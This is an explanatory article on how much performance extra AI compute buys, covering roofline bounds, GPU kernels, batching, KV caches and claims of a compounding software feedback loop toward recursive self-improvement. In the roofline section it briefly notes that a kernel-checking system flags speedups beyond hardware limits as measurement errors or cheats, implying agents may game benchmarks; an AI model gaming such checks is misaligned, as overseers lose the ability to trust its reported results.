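# Hardware limits and diminishing returns: how much performance more AI compute can buy

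## What does it mean to spend more compute on a problem?

Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers have made these systems more capable partly by using more of it, at first mostly for training and in recent years also to run the finished systems for longer. The benefit of extra compute depends on a chip's top speed on a given calculation, how much an answer improves when a system works on it for longer, and how quickly people or machines find better methods. AI systems now write some of the software that makes AI run faster, and several AI companies expect those gains to compound. Sceptics point to hardware limits and diminishing returns.

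### Models, chips and kernels

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Training sets the parameters, and inference is running the trained model to produce output. The model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each step, it computes a score for every token that could come next, and the surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In the simplest setup, a 500-token answer therefore takes about 500 passes through the model. In each pass, the chip mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers (matrices).

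The usual chip for this is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, which performs thousands of multiplications at the same time. Engineers count its work in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and measure its speed in FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second. Speed also depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can move between its main memory and its arithmetic units, because the parameters sit in main memory and must reach those units before they can be used. A chip that moves 4 trillion bytes per second needs 25 milliseconds to read a model of 100 billion bytes once, however fast its arithmetic is. Together the two rates set an upper limit, called the roofline, on the speed of any computation.

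How close a chip gets to its ceiling depends on its kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation, or a fused group of operations, on a GPU. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe kernels in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* as "small, hand-tuned code, judged on both correctness and speed". Writing one means choosing which numbers to fetch first, how to divide the work among the arithmetic units and which intermediate results to keep in fast memory near those units. These choices can make the kernel faster, but they must not change its result beyond rounding differences.

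Such a gain is often possible because general-purpose kernels must handle many input sizes. Li, Khudia and Jin describe the problem from their work at the data company Databricks in *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*. In a typical matrix multiplication, the model fixes one dimension, while the other changes with the number of tokens in each request. An engineer can write a faster kernel for one size, but it is safe to use only at that size, and few companies could afford to have experts write hundreds by hand. AI agents make this specialisation cheap enough to try.

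### Three meanings of "more inference"

People use "more inference" to mean three different things. The simplest is running the same model faster, or for more users at once. Each user gets the same answer as before, but sooner or for less money. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says faster kernels reduce energy use, waiting time and cost per token, which lets providers serve larger models to more people.

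A provider can also use more compute on a single problem during inference. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and have some procedure pick the best. Researchers call this inference scaling, and users can often set the amount. According to the DeepLearning.AI newsletter issue *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out in 2026 with five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max, at a price of $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 2,000 tokens of output cost ten cents and 200,000 cost ten dollars. The extra money may well buy a better answer, but the next user with a similar problem has to pay again.

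In a third sense, spending more compute means running AI agents that work on AI itself. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a code editor, so that it can act, see what happened and try something else. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), from the startup Recursive, describes a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, validates the outcome and uses what it has learned to choose the next experiment. AI laboratories already use a good deal of inference for this purpose. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This spending is distinctive because its results last. Once an agent has found a faster kernel, every later run on that kind of chip benefits without a new search.

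Gains in one of the three uses can help the others. A kernel that makes a model run 50% faster lets a provider offer 50% more reasoning for the same money, or lets a laboratory run 50% more agents. This does not necessarily make answers 50% better or research 50% faster, and each of those claims needs its own evidence.

### The claim that the gains will compound

The argument for compounding is that AI agents improve the software that trains and runs AI, so the same chips do more useful work. A laboratory can then run more agents, or faster ones, which find the next improvement sooner, and the process repeats. None of this requires new chips, which matters because a chip factory takes years to build, while new code can go into use the same day.

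Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* calls this circle the software feedback loop, and separates it from two slower loops in which AI improves the design of chips or speeds up their production. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that better software might raise capability dramatically on existing hardware. This is its response to sceptics, who often ask whether AI could build better chips fast enough to drive very rapid progress.

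The middle step, getting more AI labour from the same chips, has some precedent. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the number of AI models a given stock of chips can run has more than tripled each year over the past five years. That growth came from more efficient algorithms, which reach the same capability with less computation, rather than from faster kernels, which perform a given computation in less time. Chip limits directly affect gains from kernels but only indirectly affect gains from algorithms, so evidence about one can mislead about the other.

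Several companies made this claim, or something close to it, in 2026. In June, Recursive reported early work on training algorithms, training speed and GPU kernels, which it called "three core levers of AI progress". The next month, Amazon (2026) announced that Recursive would run its research system on Amazon's cloud under a $410 million agreement. Richard Socher, Recursive's chief executive, said in the announcement, "As our research loops run autonomously, that advantage will compound." His reason was that "AI is code, and AI can code." In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, strongly expects that AI could keep up its present pace until it reaches recursive self-improvement, and calls for extreme caution.

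Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic thinks this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. It also requires much more than agents writing fast kernels, which can continue for years while people still decide what to build.

These statements deserve some skepticism because Socher was announcing a commercial deal and Pachocki was relying on internal results. The deal is also hard to reconcile with a loop that needs no new chips, since an Amazon executive said in the same announcement that self-improving AI creates "a compounding demand for compute". *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) describes a similar loop in OpenAI's strategy, in which better technology brings in revenue that pays for further research and infrastructure. That loop may be powerful,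 but it depends partly on money and additional hardware, so its growth would not show that software can compound on a fixed stock of chips.

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives three conditions for the strong version of self-improvement: models must keep producing better models, each generation must bring larger improvements than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency to friction. Lambert accepts that AI is already improving AI, but he expects friction to prevent the strong version and progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

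### Linear, logarithmic and exponential growth

Under linear growth, each extra unit of input adds the same amount of output. Under exponential growth, each extra unit multiplies the output by the same factor. Logarithmic growth is the reverse of exponential growth, so each multiplication of the input by the same factor adds the same amount of output. The table shows three invented quantities that start out the same.

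| Units of input | Linear | Logarithmic | Exponential |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 80 |
| 8 | 80 | 40 | 1,280 |
| 16 | 160 | 50 | 327,680 |

For an input of *x* units, the columns are 10*x*, 10 + 10 log₂ *x*, and 5 × 2ˣ. Their values are identical in the first two rows, so those rows alone can't show which column is which. Real trends are also hard to tell apart early on. Lambert writes that "the bottom of every sigmoid [S-shaped curve] feels like an exponential," and a curve that starts out exponential may flatten as it nears some limit.

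On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiples, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Logarithmic growth looks like a straight line when the *input* is on such an axis, and exponential growth looks like a straight line when the *output* is. A straight line that plots accuracy against the logarithm of compute therefore shows diminishing returns, although at a glance it looks like steady progress.

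Exponential and logarithmic growth can also cancel out. Suppose that a score follows the logarithmic column and that spending doubles every year. After *t* years the input is 2ᵗ and the score is 10 + 10*t*, so the score rises linearly, by ten points a year, as long as spending keeps doubling. In the same example, a kernel that makes the model run 50% faster, and so lets a provider buy 50% more inference for the same money, gives a one-time gain of a little under six points.

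Exponential growth can be slow or fast. A quantity that grows by 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, while one that quadruples every year doubles in six months. Socher's "will compound" could describe either rate.

### Moving along a frontier and shifting it

More compute usually improves one thing at the expense of another. For example, a provider might be able to run the same model in three ways. Option A gives each user 200 tokens per second at $8 per million tokens, option B gives 50 at $2, and option C gives 40 at $5. Nobody has a reason to pick C, because B is both faster and cheaper. The choice between A and B depends on whether the user cares more about speed or cost. Economists say that A and B form the Pareto frontier, the set of options in which no goal can improve without another getting worse.

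A customer who switches from B to A moves along the frontier, paying four times as much for four times the speed, with no gain in efficiency. If an engineer or an AI agent writes kernels that make the whole model run 1.5 times as fast on the same chips, the frontier itself shifts. Option B then provides 75 tokens per second at about $1.33, which is both faster and cheaper than before.

Accuracy can replace speed in this example. A user who raises a model's reasoning effort moves along a frontier of accuracy and cost, whereas a new model that reaches the same accuracy with fewer tokens shifts the frontier. A higher benchmark score reported without its cost could come from either. Friar writes that OpenAI aims to stay on the frontier of capability, speed, reliability, efficiency and cost, and that "the frontier keeps moving". The shifts are what matter for the software feedback loop, because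 on a fixed stock of chips, a move along the frontier trades one gain for another and leaves no additional labour for the next round.

### What kind of limit?

Some limits on these gains are physical. For a given computation on a given chip, the chip's arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth set a minimum running time that no kernel can beat. The checking system that Li and colleagues built therefore flags any speedup that would exceed what the GPU's bandwidth and arithmetic rate allow, because such a result must be a measurement error or a cheat. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 235 kernel problems that scores kernels by how close they come to the hardware limit ("SOL" stands for speed of light) instead of by their speedup over older software. The limit does not carry over to a different chip, or to a different computation that gives an equally good answer.

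Researchers measure diminishing returns to longer reasoning by giving a model more tokens or more attempts and plotting how its accuracy changes. No law of physics fixes the slope of that curve. A new training method could make it steeper, and the curve for one kind of task may be a poor guide to the curve for another. A flattening curve is a reason to expect less improvement from the next dollar spent, but only as confidently as the data allow.

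Research also has bottlenecks, steps that stay slow while others speed up. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, shows how much they limit the overall speedup. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Suppose a project takes eight days of coding and two days of test runs. Agents that code ten times as fast cut it from 10 days to 2.8, a speedup of about 3.6, but even instant coding could not bring it below two days. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the code. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort, and it lists compute as another constraint. In *CompoundingKernel*, Dumoulin (2026) found that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limited how far a search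 for kernels could scale.

Unlike a physical bound, a bottleneck can change. Someone might automate the review or buy more GPUs for the measurements. In the ten-day project, better kernels could also shorten the two days of test runs, until those runs reach the chip's physical bound. To shorten them further, the laboratory would need a different computation, more chips or fewer tests.

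## How does the roofline set a maximum speed for a computation?

The roofline model lets an engineer work out a kernel's speed limit by hand, often before anyone has written the kernel.

### A model for unfamiliar chips

Samuel Williams began work on the model at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-2000s. According to Berkeley Lab's *Roofline Model Boosts Manycore Code Optimization Efforts*, he wanted to know how fast IBM's Cell processor would run scientific programs, but neither the chip nor a simulator was available yet. He therefore calculated an upper limit on its speed from its bottlenecks. His thesis adviser, David Patterson, named a later, visual version of the model "Roofline".

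*Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009) presented the model as a rough guide to what was holding a program back on any of the new multicore chips, one that "need not be perfect, just insightful". Nearly all desktop and server processors had followed a similar design, and programmers had learned how to write fast code for it. The new chips differed much more from one another. Some had a few complex cores and others had many simple ones. Some replaced caches, which automatically keep recently used data close to the arithmetic units, with memory that programmers had to manage themselves. Engineers still use the model, and OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* plots the same limit for programs on current GPUs and on Google's TPUs (tensor processing units).

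### Two forms of one limit

Suppose a computation performs *W* FLOPs and moves *Q* bytes, on a chip with a peak speed of *P* FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of *B* bytes per second. The arithmetic takes at least *W*/*P* seconds, and moving the data takes at least *Q*/*B* seconds. At best, the chip does both at once, fetching the next numbers while it works on the current ones. Even then, it can't finish before the slower of the two activities does:

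shortest time = max(*W*/*P*, *Q*/*B*)

This is the speed-of-light bound. Dividing *W* by it gives the highest speed the computation can reach. If the arithmetic is slower, that speed is simply *P*. If the memory traffic is slower, it is *W* ÷ (*Q*/*B*), or (*W*/*Q*) × *B*. The lower of these two speeds is the limit:

attainable FLOP/s = min(*P*, *I* × *B*), where *I* = *W*/*Q*

The ratio *I* is the arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs the computation performs for each byte it moves. Williams and colleagues preferred "operational intensity", partly because "arithmetic intensity" then referred to traffic between the processor and its caches, and they wanted to count only the bytes that reach main memory. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* from Google DeepMind, treats the two terms as synonyms.

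On a graph with intensity along the bottom and speed up the side, *I* × *B* slopes upward and *P* is flat, so together they look like the edge of a roof. A kernel under the slope is memory-bound, because its arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data, and one under the flat part is compute-bound. The two lines meet at the ridge point, where the intensity equals *P*/*B*. A kernel needs at least this intensity to reach the chip's full arithmetic speed.

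### The ridge points of real chips

The H100, a widely used AI chip from NVIDIA, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s on ordinary matrices. NVIDIA lists twice that speed, 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, with an asterisk. How To Scale Your Model points out that the asterisk means "with sparsity", because the chip reaches the listed speed only on matrices with zeros in a regular pattern. The memory bandwidth is 3.35 trillion bytes (3.35 terabytes, or TB) per second, so the ridge point is 989/3.35, or about 295 FLOPs per byte. Since a 16-bit number takes up two bytes, the chip must perform about 590 operations for every number it moves to keep its arithmetic units busy.

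NVIDIA lists its newer Rubin GPU, which went into full production in 2026, at 4,000 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s without sparsity and 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The table also shows the ridge points for smaller number formats, which let both chips calculate faster.

| Chip | Number format | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point (FLOPs per byte) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100 | 16-bit | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
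| H100 | 8-bit | 1,979 | 3.35 | 591 |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 4,000 | 19.2 | 208 |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 17,500 | 19.2 | 911 |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 35,000 | 19.2 | 1,823 |

For 16-bit numbers, the ridge point fell from the older chip to the newer one, because bandwidth rose 5.7 times and arithmetic only 4 times. For 8-bit numbers, it rose by more than half. An earlier technical article from NVIDIA gave Rubin a bandwidth of up to 22 TB/s. The official figure is now 19.2 TB/s, which raises the minimum running time of every memory-bound kernel on the chip by about 15%.

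Peak arithmetic alone can be a poor guide to speed. AMD's four-core Opteron X4 had slightly more than four times the peak arithmetic of the two-core X2 it replaced, but the same memory bandwidth. Williams and colleagues found that the ridge point rose from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOPs per byte, so kernels with an intensity of 1.0 or less gained nothing from the extra arithmetic.

They also ran four scientific kernels on four machines, and all 16 results stayed within the model's predicted limits. The Intel Xeon had the highest peak, 75 billion FLOP/s, and the Sun UltraSPARC T2+ had the lowest, 19 billion. But when multiplying a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros) by a vector, the Sun machine reached 7.3 billion FLOP/s and the Xeon only 2.8 billion. This kernel performs one operation for every four bytes, and the Sun machine had far more usable memory bandwidth.

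### Multiplying by a matrix and by a vector

The intensity of matrix multiplication, the bulk of a language model's work, depends on the matrices' shapes. Take two *n* × *n* matrices of 16-bit numbers. Each of the *n*² entries in the result takes *n* multiplications and *n* − 1 additions, so the whole product takes about 2*n*³ FLOPs. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, each 2*n*² bytes, for a total of 6*n*² bytes. The intensity is therefore 2*n*³/6*n*², or *n*/3 FLOPs per byte. It grows with the size of the matrices because the chip uses each input number *n* times.

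For *n* = 1,024 the intensity is about 341, slightly above the H100's ridge point. The arithmetic takes at least 2.17 microseconds and the memory traffic at least 1.88, so no kernel can compute this product on an H100 in less than 2.17 microseconds.

Multiplying a matrix by a vector has a much lower intensity. The result has only *n* entries, so the computation takes about 2*n*² FLOPs, but the chip must still read the entire matrix, which is 2*n*² bytes. The two vectors add only 4*n* bytes. The chip uses each number in the matrix only once, so the intensity stays at about 1 FLOP per byte however large the matrix is. At that intensity, an H100 can't exceed about 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, a third of 1% of its peak.

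The next table gives the shortest possible running time for three such computations on an H100 and on hypothetical versions of the chip with twice the arithmetic speed or twice the bandwidth.

| Computation (16-bit) | Intensity | H100 | Twice the arithmetic | Twice the bandwidth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Matrix × matrix, *n* = 1,024 | 341 | 2.17 µs | 1.88 µs | 2.17 µs |
| Matrix × matrix, *n* = 8,192 | 2,731 | 1,112 µs | 556 µs | 1,112 µs |
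| Matrix × vector, *n* = 8,192 | 1 | 40.1 µs | 40.1 µs | 20.0 µs |

Doubling the arithmetic speed does not make the matrix-vector product faster, because its arithmetic needs only 0.14 of the 40.1 microseconds. The large matrix product becomes twice as fast. The small one speeds up by only 16%, because it then becomes memory-bound. NVIDIA's GPUs get most of their advertised speed from tensor cores, special units that multiply small matrices. *Can Tensor Cores Benefit Memory-Bound Kernels? (No!)* (2025) concludes that these units do not benefit memory-bound computations.

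Most multiplications in a language model fall somewhere between these cases. For an *m* × *k* matrix times a *k* × *n* matrix in 16-bit numbers, the intensity is *mkn*/(*mk* + *kn* + *mn*). Huang, Tsai and colleagues observe in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that the smallest of the three dimensions limits this ratio, so a very large matrix doesn't help if the other one is thin. In *RooflineBench*, Bi, Chen and colleagues (2026) get an intensity of about 1 for a whole language model that generates one token at a time for a single user, since each two-byte parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token.

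### What the bound holds fixed

The speed-of-light bound assumes that the chip's arithmetic speed and bandwidth, the number format, the operations and the bytes moved are fixed. Changing any of them changes the bound.

A chip's arithmetic speed depends on its clock frequency, so one chip can have more than one bound. Lin and colleagues calculate the bound for a stated frequency, and they locked their GPUs' clocks at 1,500 MHz while measuring their kernel benchmark.

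Changing the number format can affect both the arithmetic time and the memory time. 8-bit numbers take up half the space of 16-bit numbers, and an H100 calculates with them twice as fast. If a kernel uses them throughout, both times halve, and so does the bound. How To Scale Your Model also works through a mixed case, in which a model stores its parameters in 8 bits but calculates in 16. This nearly halves the memory time when the parameters make up most of the traffic, but it leaves the arithmetic time unchanged, so it helps only memory-bound kernels. On Rubin, 8-bit arithmetic is more than four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, but the numbers are still half the size. A product of two square matrices therefore becomes compute-bound at *n* = 625 in 16-bit numbers but only at about *n* = 1,367 in 8-bit numbers. Smaller formats are also less precise, and the roofline does not show whether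 the model's answers remain as good.

Programmers can often reduce the bytes moved while keeping the arithmetic the same. Suppose one kernel multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices and another adds a third matrix to the result, all in 16-bit numbers. Run separately, each kernel reads two matrices and writes one, so together they move 12*n*² bytes. A fused kernel keeps the product on the chip for the addition, so it reads three matrices and writes one, moving 8*n*² bytes. Adding up separate bounds for the two kernels therefore gives a "limit" that a fused kernel may beat. To avoid this, Lin and colleagues count the bytes for the fused computation.

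Williams and colleagues give the example of a kernel from fluid dynamics. Processors normally load data into the cache before overwriting it, even when the program will replace all of it. Writing results straight to memory avoids this load, which raises the kernel's intensity from 0.70 to 1.07 FLOPs per byte and its memory-bound speed limit by about half. They advise programmers to improve a kernel's intensity before trying other optimisations.

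An algorithm that needs fewer operations also changes the bound. Lin and colleagues calculate their bounds from the shapes of the matrices, not their values, so a kernel that exploits repeated or compressible data could legitimately finish sooner than those bounds allow.

### Why real kernels run below the roofline

Few kernels reach the limit. Schreiber's *Inference Performance from First Principles*, which models the speed of language models for the AI company Aleph Alpha, corrects for this using the measured performance of kernels. DeepGEMM, a library for fast matrix multiplication, reaches about 1,550 of a possible 1,980 trillion FLOP/s, or 78%. FlashMLA, a kernel for the attention step in which a model relates tokens to one another, reaches about 66% of the peak arithmetic rate.

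Some of the loss comes from the time it takes to start a kernel, which the roofline leaves out. An extra 2 microseconds would nearly double the running time of the small matrix product in the table, but would add only 0.2% to that of the large one. Schreiber finds that fixed delays of this kind matter mainly for models with fewer than a billion parameters. Bi and colleagues increased the number of layers in a small model from 2 to 64 on an Apple M1 Pro, a laptop chip, and found that its speed in FLOP/s rose. They attribute the rise partly to spreading the start-up time over more work.

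The bound also assumes that arithmetic and memory traffic overlap perfectly. With no overlap, the chip would take *W*/*P* + *Q*/*B* seconds, which for the small matrix product is 4.05 microseconds instead of 2.17. A lack of overlap can at most double the time, since the sum of two numbers is at most twice the larger one. How To Scale Your Model reports that engineers can usually come close to perfect overlap.

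Reaching the full memory bandwidth also takes work. The Opteron X2 could read 15 billion bytes per second in the Berkeley tests, but only if the program requested data well before it needed them, stored them near the processor that would use them and read them in order. Williams and colleagues measured 11 billion without the early requests, 4.8 billion if the data were also in the wrong place, and 2.7 billion with only the in-order reading. They drew these lower limits on the graph as "ceilings" under the roof to show programmers which improvement to try next and how much speed it might add. A skilled engineer or an AI agent can help most by making these improvements.

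Code can't fix a shortage of power, however. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a chip that reaches its power or temperature limit slows its clock. Lin and colleagues list both limits as reasons a kernel may be unable to reach its calculated bound. *How To Scale Your Model* reports that H100s and the newer B200s usually reach only 80–85% of their claimed peak speed, while Google's TPUs reach closer to 95%.

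An engineer can allow for some of this by using measured speeds instead of the official ones, as Williams and colleagues did for bandwidth. This makes the bound a more realistic target, but a kernel may later exceed it if someone finds a way to get more bandwidth from the same memory. Only a bound based on the hardware's maximum speeds is guaranteed to hold for every kernel.

### Counting the bytes more realistically

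The intensity reaches *n*/3 only if the chip reads every input number from main memory exactly once. To do that, it would have to keep each number in on-chip memory until it had finished with it, but large matrices don't fit there. The kernel therefore splits the work into tiles and loads parts of the matrices repeatedly.

Suppose the chip computes the matrix product in square tiles *b* numbers wide. Each tile takes 2*b*²*n* FLOPs and needs *b* rows of one matrix and *b* columns of the other, each *n* numbers long, which is 4*bn* bytes in 16-bit numbers. If all of them come from main memory, the intensity is *b*/2 FLOPs per byte (ignoring the bytes written for the result), regardless of the size of the matrices. Tiles 256 wide give an intensity of 128, less than half the H100's ridge point. Caches help by serving many of the repeated loads, but they are limited in size too.

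Huang and colleagues measured memory traffic on an A100, the predecessor of the H100, while multiplying two matrices about 4,000 numbers wide. The traffic to main memory was 6.5 times the theoretical minimum, and the traffic between two levels of on-chip memory was 32 times the minimum. If a 16-bit product with *n* = 4,096 had the same 6.5-fold excess on an H100, its intensity would fall from 1,365 to 210, making it memory-bound instead of compute-bound. Its shortest possible time would rise from 139 to 195 microseconds, so the simple bound would overstate its maximum speed by 40%.

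The excess on the A100 came partly from how the software divided up the work and partly from the limited size of the on-chip memory. A better kernel could improve only the division of work. Orojenesis, which Huang and colleagues introduce, calculates how much traffic is unavoidable for a given amount of on-chip memory.

Orojenesis replaces the real chip with a much simpler machine that has one processing unit, one buffer of adjustable size and an unlimited main memory. A program goes through every way of splitting and ordering the computation on this machine. For each one, it records how large the buffer must be and how many bytes move to and from main memory. The lowest traffic at each buffer size forms a curve that falls as the buffer grows. On a real chip, parallel units may need their own copies of the same data, which can only increase the traffic or use up some of the buffer. The curve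 is therefore still a valid minimum for a real chip, though the chip may be unable to reach it.

For matrix multiplication, Huang and colleagues found that the buffer must hold roughly the smallest of the three matrices before traffic can fall to its theoretical minimum. With 16-bit numbers, this takes about 2 megabytes for square matrices with *n* = 1,024 and about 34 megabytes for *n* = 4,096, so the simple bound is more reliable for small products than for large ones. However, large products have higher intensity, so extra traffic slows them only if it pushes them below the ridge point. Because the simple bound can be unreliable, the tool that Lin and colleagues use to calculate their bounds can apply Orojenesis.

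### How much speed is left to gain

A kernel running at a fraction *u* of its speed-of-light bound can be sped up by at most a factor of 1/*u*. That limit is tenfold for a kernel at 10% of its bound and twofold for one at 50%.

Multiplying the 8,192-wide matrix by a vector takes at least 40 microseconds on an H100. An inefficient kernel might take 400. Three successive improvements could each double its speed, cutting the time to 200, 100 and then 50 microseconds. That trend can't continue to 25 microseconds, which is below the minimum. Each doubling also saves less time than the one before, first 200 microseconds, then 100, then 50.

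At 50 microseconds, such a kernel already uses 80% of the H100's memory bandwidth, which limits its speed. It uses less than 0.3% of the chip's peak arithmetic throughput, so looking only at that measure would make it seem to have much more room for improvement than it does.

If a kernel runs at 80% of its roofline bound, no engineer or AI system can make the same computation more than 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as fast on the same chip. The possible gain may be even smaller, because the bound itself can be too optimistic. If an H100 can sustain only 80–85% of its claimed peak, a compute-bound kernel at 80% of the bound based on that peak may have almost nothing left to gain.

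## Why does running a language model trade speed against cost?

A provider that runs a language model for one user on one GPU leaves almost all of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Serving more users at once uses more of that capacity and makes each token cheaper. Spreading the model over more chips makes each token arrive sooner but usually cost more.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

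Inference has two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in a single pass, and during decode, it generates the answer one token per pass. Both phases require about two FLOPs per parameter for each token, but they use memory very differently.

The parameters, or weights, of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 70 GB when stored in 8 bits each, which just fits into the 80 GB of memory that NVIDIA lists for the H100. Reading them once at 3.35 TB/s takes 20.9 milliseconds. If the model also calculates in 8 bits, the chip can do the roughly 140 billion FLOPs needed for one token in only 0.07 milliseconds at its 8-bit peak.

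For a 2,000-token prompt, the chip still needs to read the weights only once, because it applies each weight to all 2,000 tokens. The reading takes 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 141, so prefill is compute-bound. Prefill is compute-bound for any prompt longer than about 295 tokens, and the chip can process at most about 14,100 prompt tokens per second.

Decode can't work this way, because the model needs each token before it can compute the next. Every new token requires reading all 70 GB again, so one user gets at most 48 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units are busy about 0.3% of the time. Dividing memory bandwidth by model size also gives the limit for a phone. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) calculates about 19 tokens per second for an 8-billion-parameter model that fills 4 GB, running on a phone that reads 77 GB per second. This is close to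 what current phones achieve.

Prices reflect the difference between the phases. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Input that the provider has already processed and stored costs $0.20 per million tokens, because the provider can skip prefill.

### Serving many users at once

Providers produce more tokens with each chip by batching, or processing several requests in the same pass. The chip reads each weight once per pass and uses it for one token of every request. The table shows the effect of batching for the 70-billion-parameter model, ignoring everything except the weights. It assumes that an H100 costs $2 an hour, as *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) does.

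| Users at once | Time per pass (ms) | Tokens/s for each user | Tokens/s in total | Cost per million tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20.9 | 48 | 48 | $11.61 |
| 10 | 20.9 | 48 | 479 | $1.16 |
| 100 | 20.9 | 48 | 4,786 | $0.12 |
| 295 | 20.9 | 48 | 14,100 | $0.04 |
| 590 | 41.7 | 24 | 14,100 | $0.04 |

Up to 295 users, the chip can produce more output at no extra cost and without slowing anyone down. Beyond that, the arithmetic takes longer than reading the weights, so adding users only slows everyone down. Erdil gives the formula for this critical batch size as *p* × *C*/(2 × *B*), where *p* is the number of bytes per weight, *C* the chip's FLOP/s and *B* its memory bandwidth. For 8-bit weights, it is half the ridge point of 591, because each user adds two FLOPs for every byte the chip reads.

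Real systems gain less from batching than the idealised table suggests. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites tests on NVIDIA's older A800 GPUs in which going from 8 to 48 simultaneous requests cut the cost per token by a factor of 2.6, rather than the factor of six expected from the table.

### The memory that each user needs

The main thing missing from the table is the KV cache. For every token in the prompt and the answer so far, the model stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, that later tokens need in the attention step. In the layout of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, each of the 80 layers stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each 128 numbers long. In 16-bit numbers this comes to

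2 × 8 × 128 × 80 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes,

or about 0.33 MB per token. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, list the same figure as 320 KiB.

After loading the weights, the H100 has 10 GB of memory left, enough for about 30,500 tokens of cache. If each user's conversation is 4,000 tokens long, only seven users fit. To fit 295, the provider would have to limit each to about 100 tokens. With seven users, the chip must also read 9 GB of cache in every pass, so each user gets 42 tokens per second instead of 48. A million tokens then cost $1.88, nearly 50 times the lowest figure in the table.

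More memory would let the provider serve more users, but it would not bring the cost back to four cents. Users share the weights but not their caches, so at 4,000 tokens of context, each additional user adds 0.39 milliseconds of reading and only 0.07 milliseconds of arithmetic for the weights. Reading therefore takes longer than arithmetic at any batch size. For this model, that is true whenever the average context is longer than about 720 tokens, and many prompts are much longer.

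Erdil works through a more extreme case, the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large 2 with a context of 100,000 tokens. Each user's cache is 36 GB, and the chips must read all of it for every new token. With more than seven users, the chips spend more time reading caches than reading the model's 244 GB of weights. At $2 per GPU-hour, reading the caches alone costs about $6 per million output tokens, and batching can't reduce that. Engineers can shrink the cache by changing how the model computes attention.

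Long prompts also slow down answers for other users. If the same GPU handles both prefill and decoding, the prefill for each new request interrupts the decoding of everyone else's answers. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes how the big laboratories avoid this by running the two phases on separate groups of GPUs. But the prefill group must then send each finished cache over the network, which is about 500 MB for an 8,192-token prompt to DeepSeek R1.

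### Splitting the model over more chips

Batching makes tokens cheaper but never gives any one user more than 48 tokens per second. To go faster, the provider can divide every matrix among *N* chips, so that each reads only its own share of the weights. The chips then hold partial results, which they have to add together and share before the model can continue. This exchange, called an all-reduce, happens several times in each layer. For a small batch,

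time per token ≈ *S*/(*N* × *B*) + *L* × *r* × *t*,

where *S* is the number of bytes to read, *L* the number of layers, *r* the number of exchanges per layer and *t* the delay for each exchange. More chips shrink the first term but not the second.

The next table illustrates the case of one user with a short prompt. It assumes 80 layers, two exchanges per layer and a constant delay of 10 microseconds per exchange, which adds up to 1.6 milliseconds per token.

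| H100s | Reading weights (ms) | Exchanges (ms) | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20.9 | 0 | 48 | $12 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 1.6 | 83 | $13 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 237 | $19 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 344 | $26 |
| 64 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 519 | $68 |

With these assumptions, the speed cannot exceed 625 tokens per second, however many chips are used. Going from 8 chips to 64 only slightly more than doubles the speed, and each token costs 3.7 times as much.

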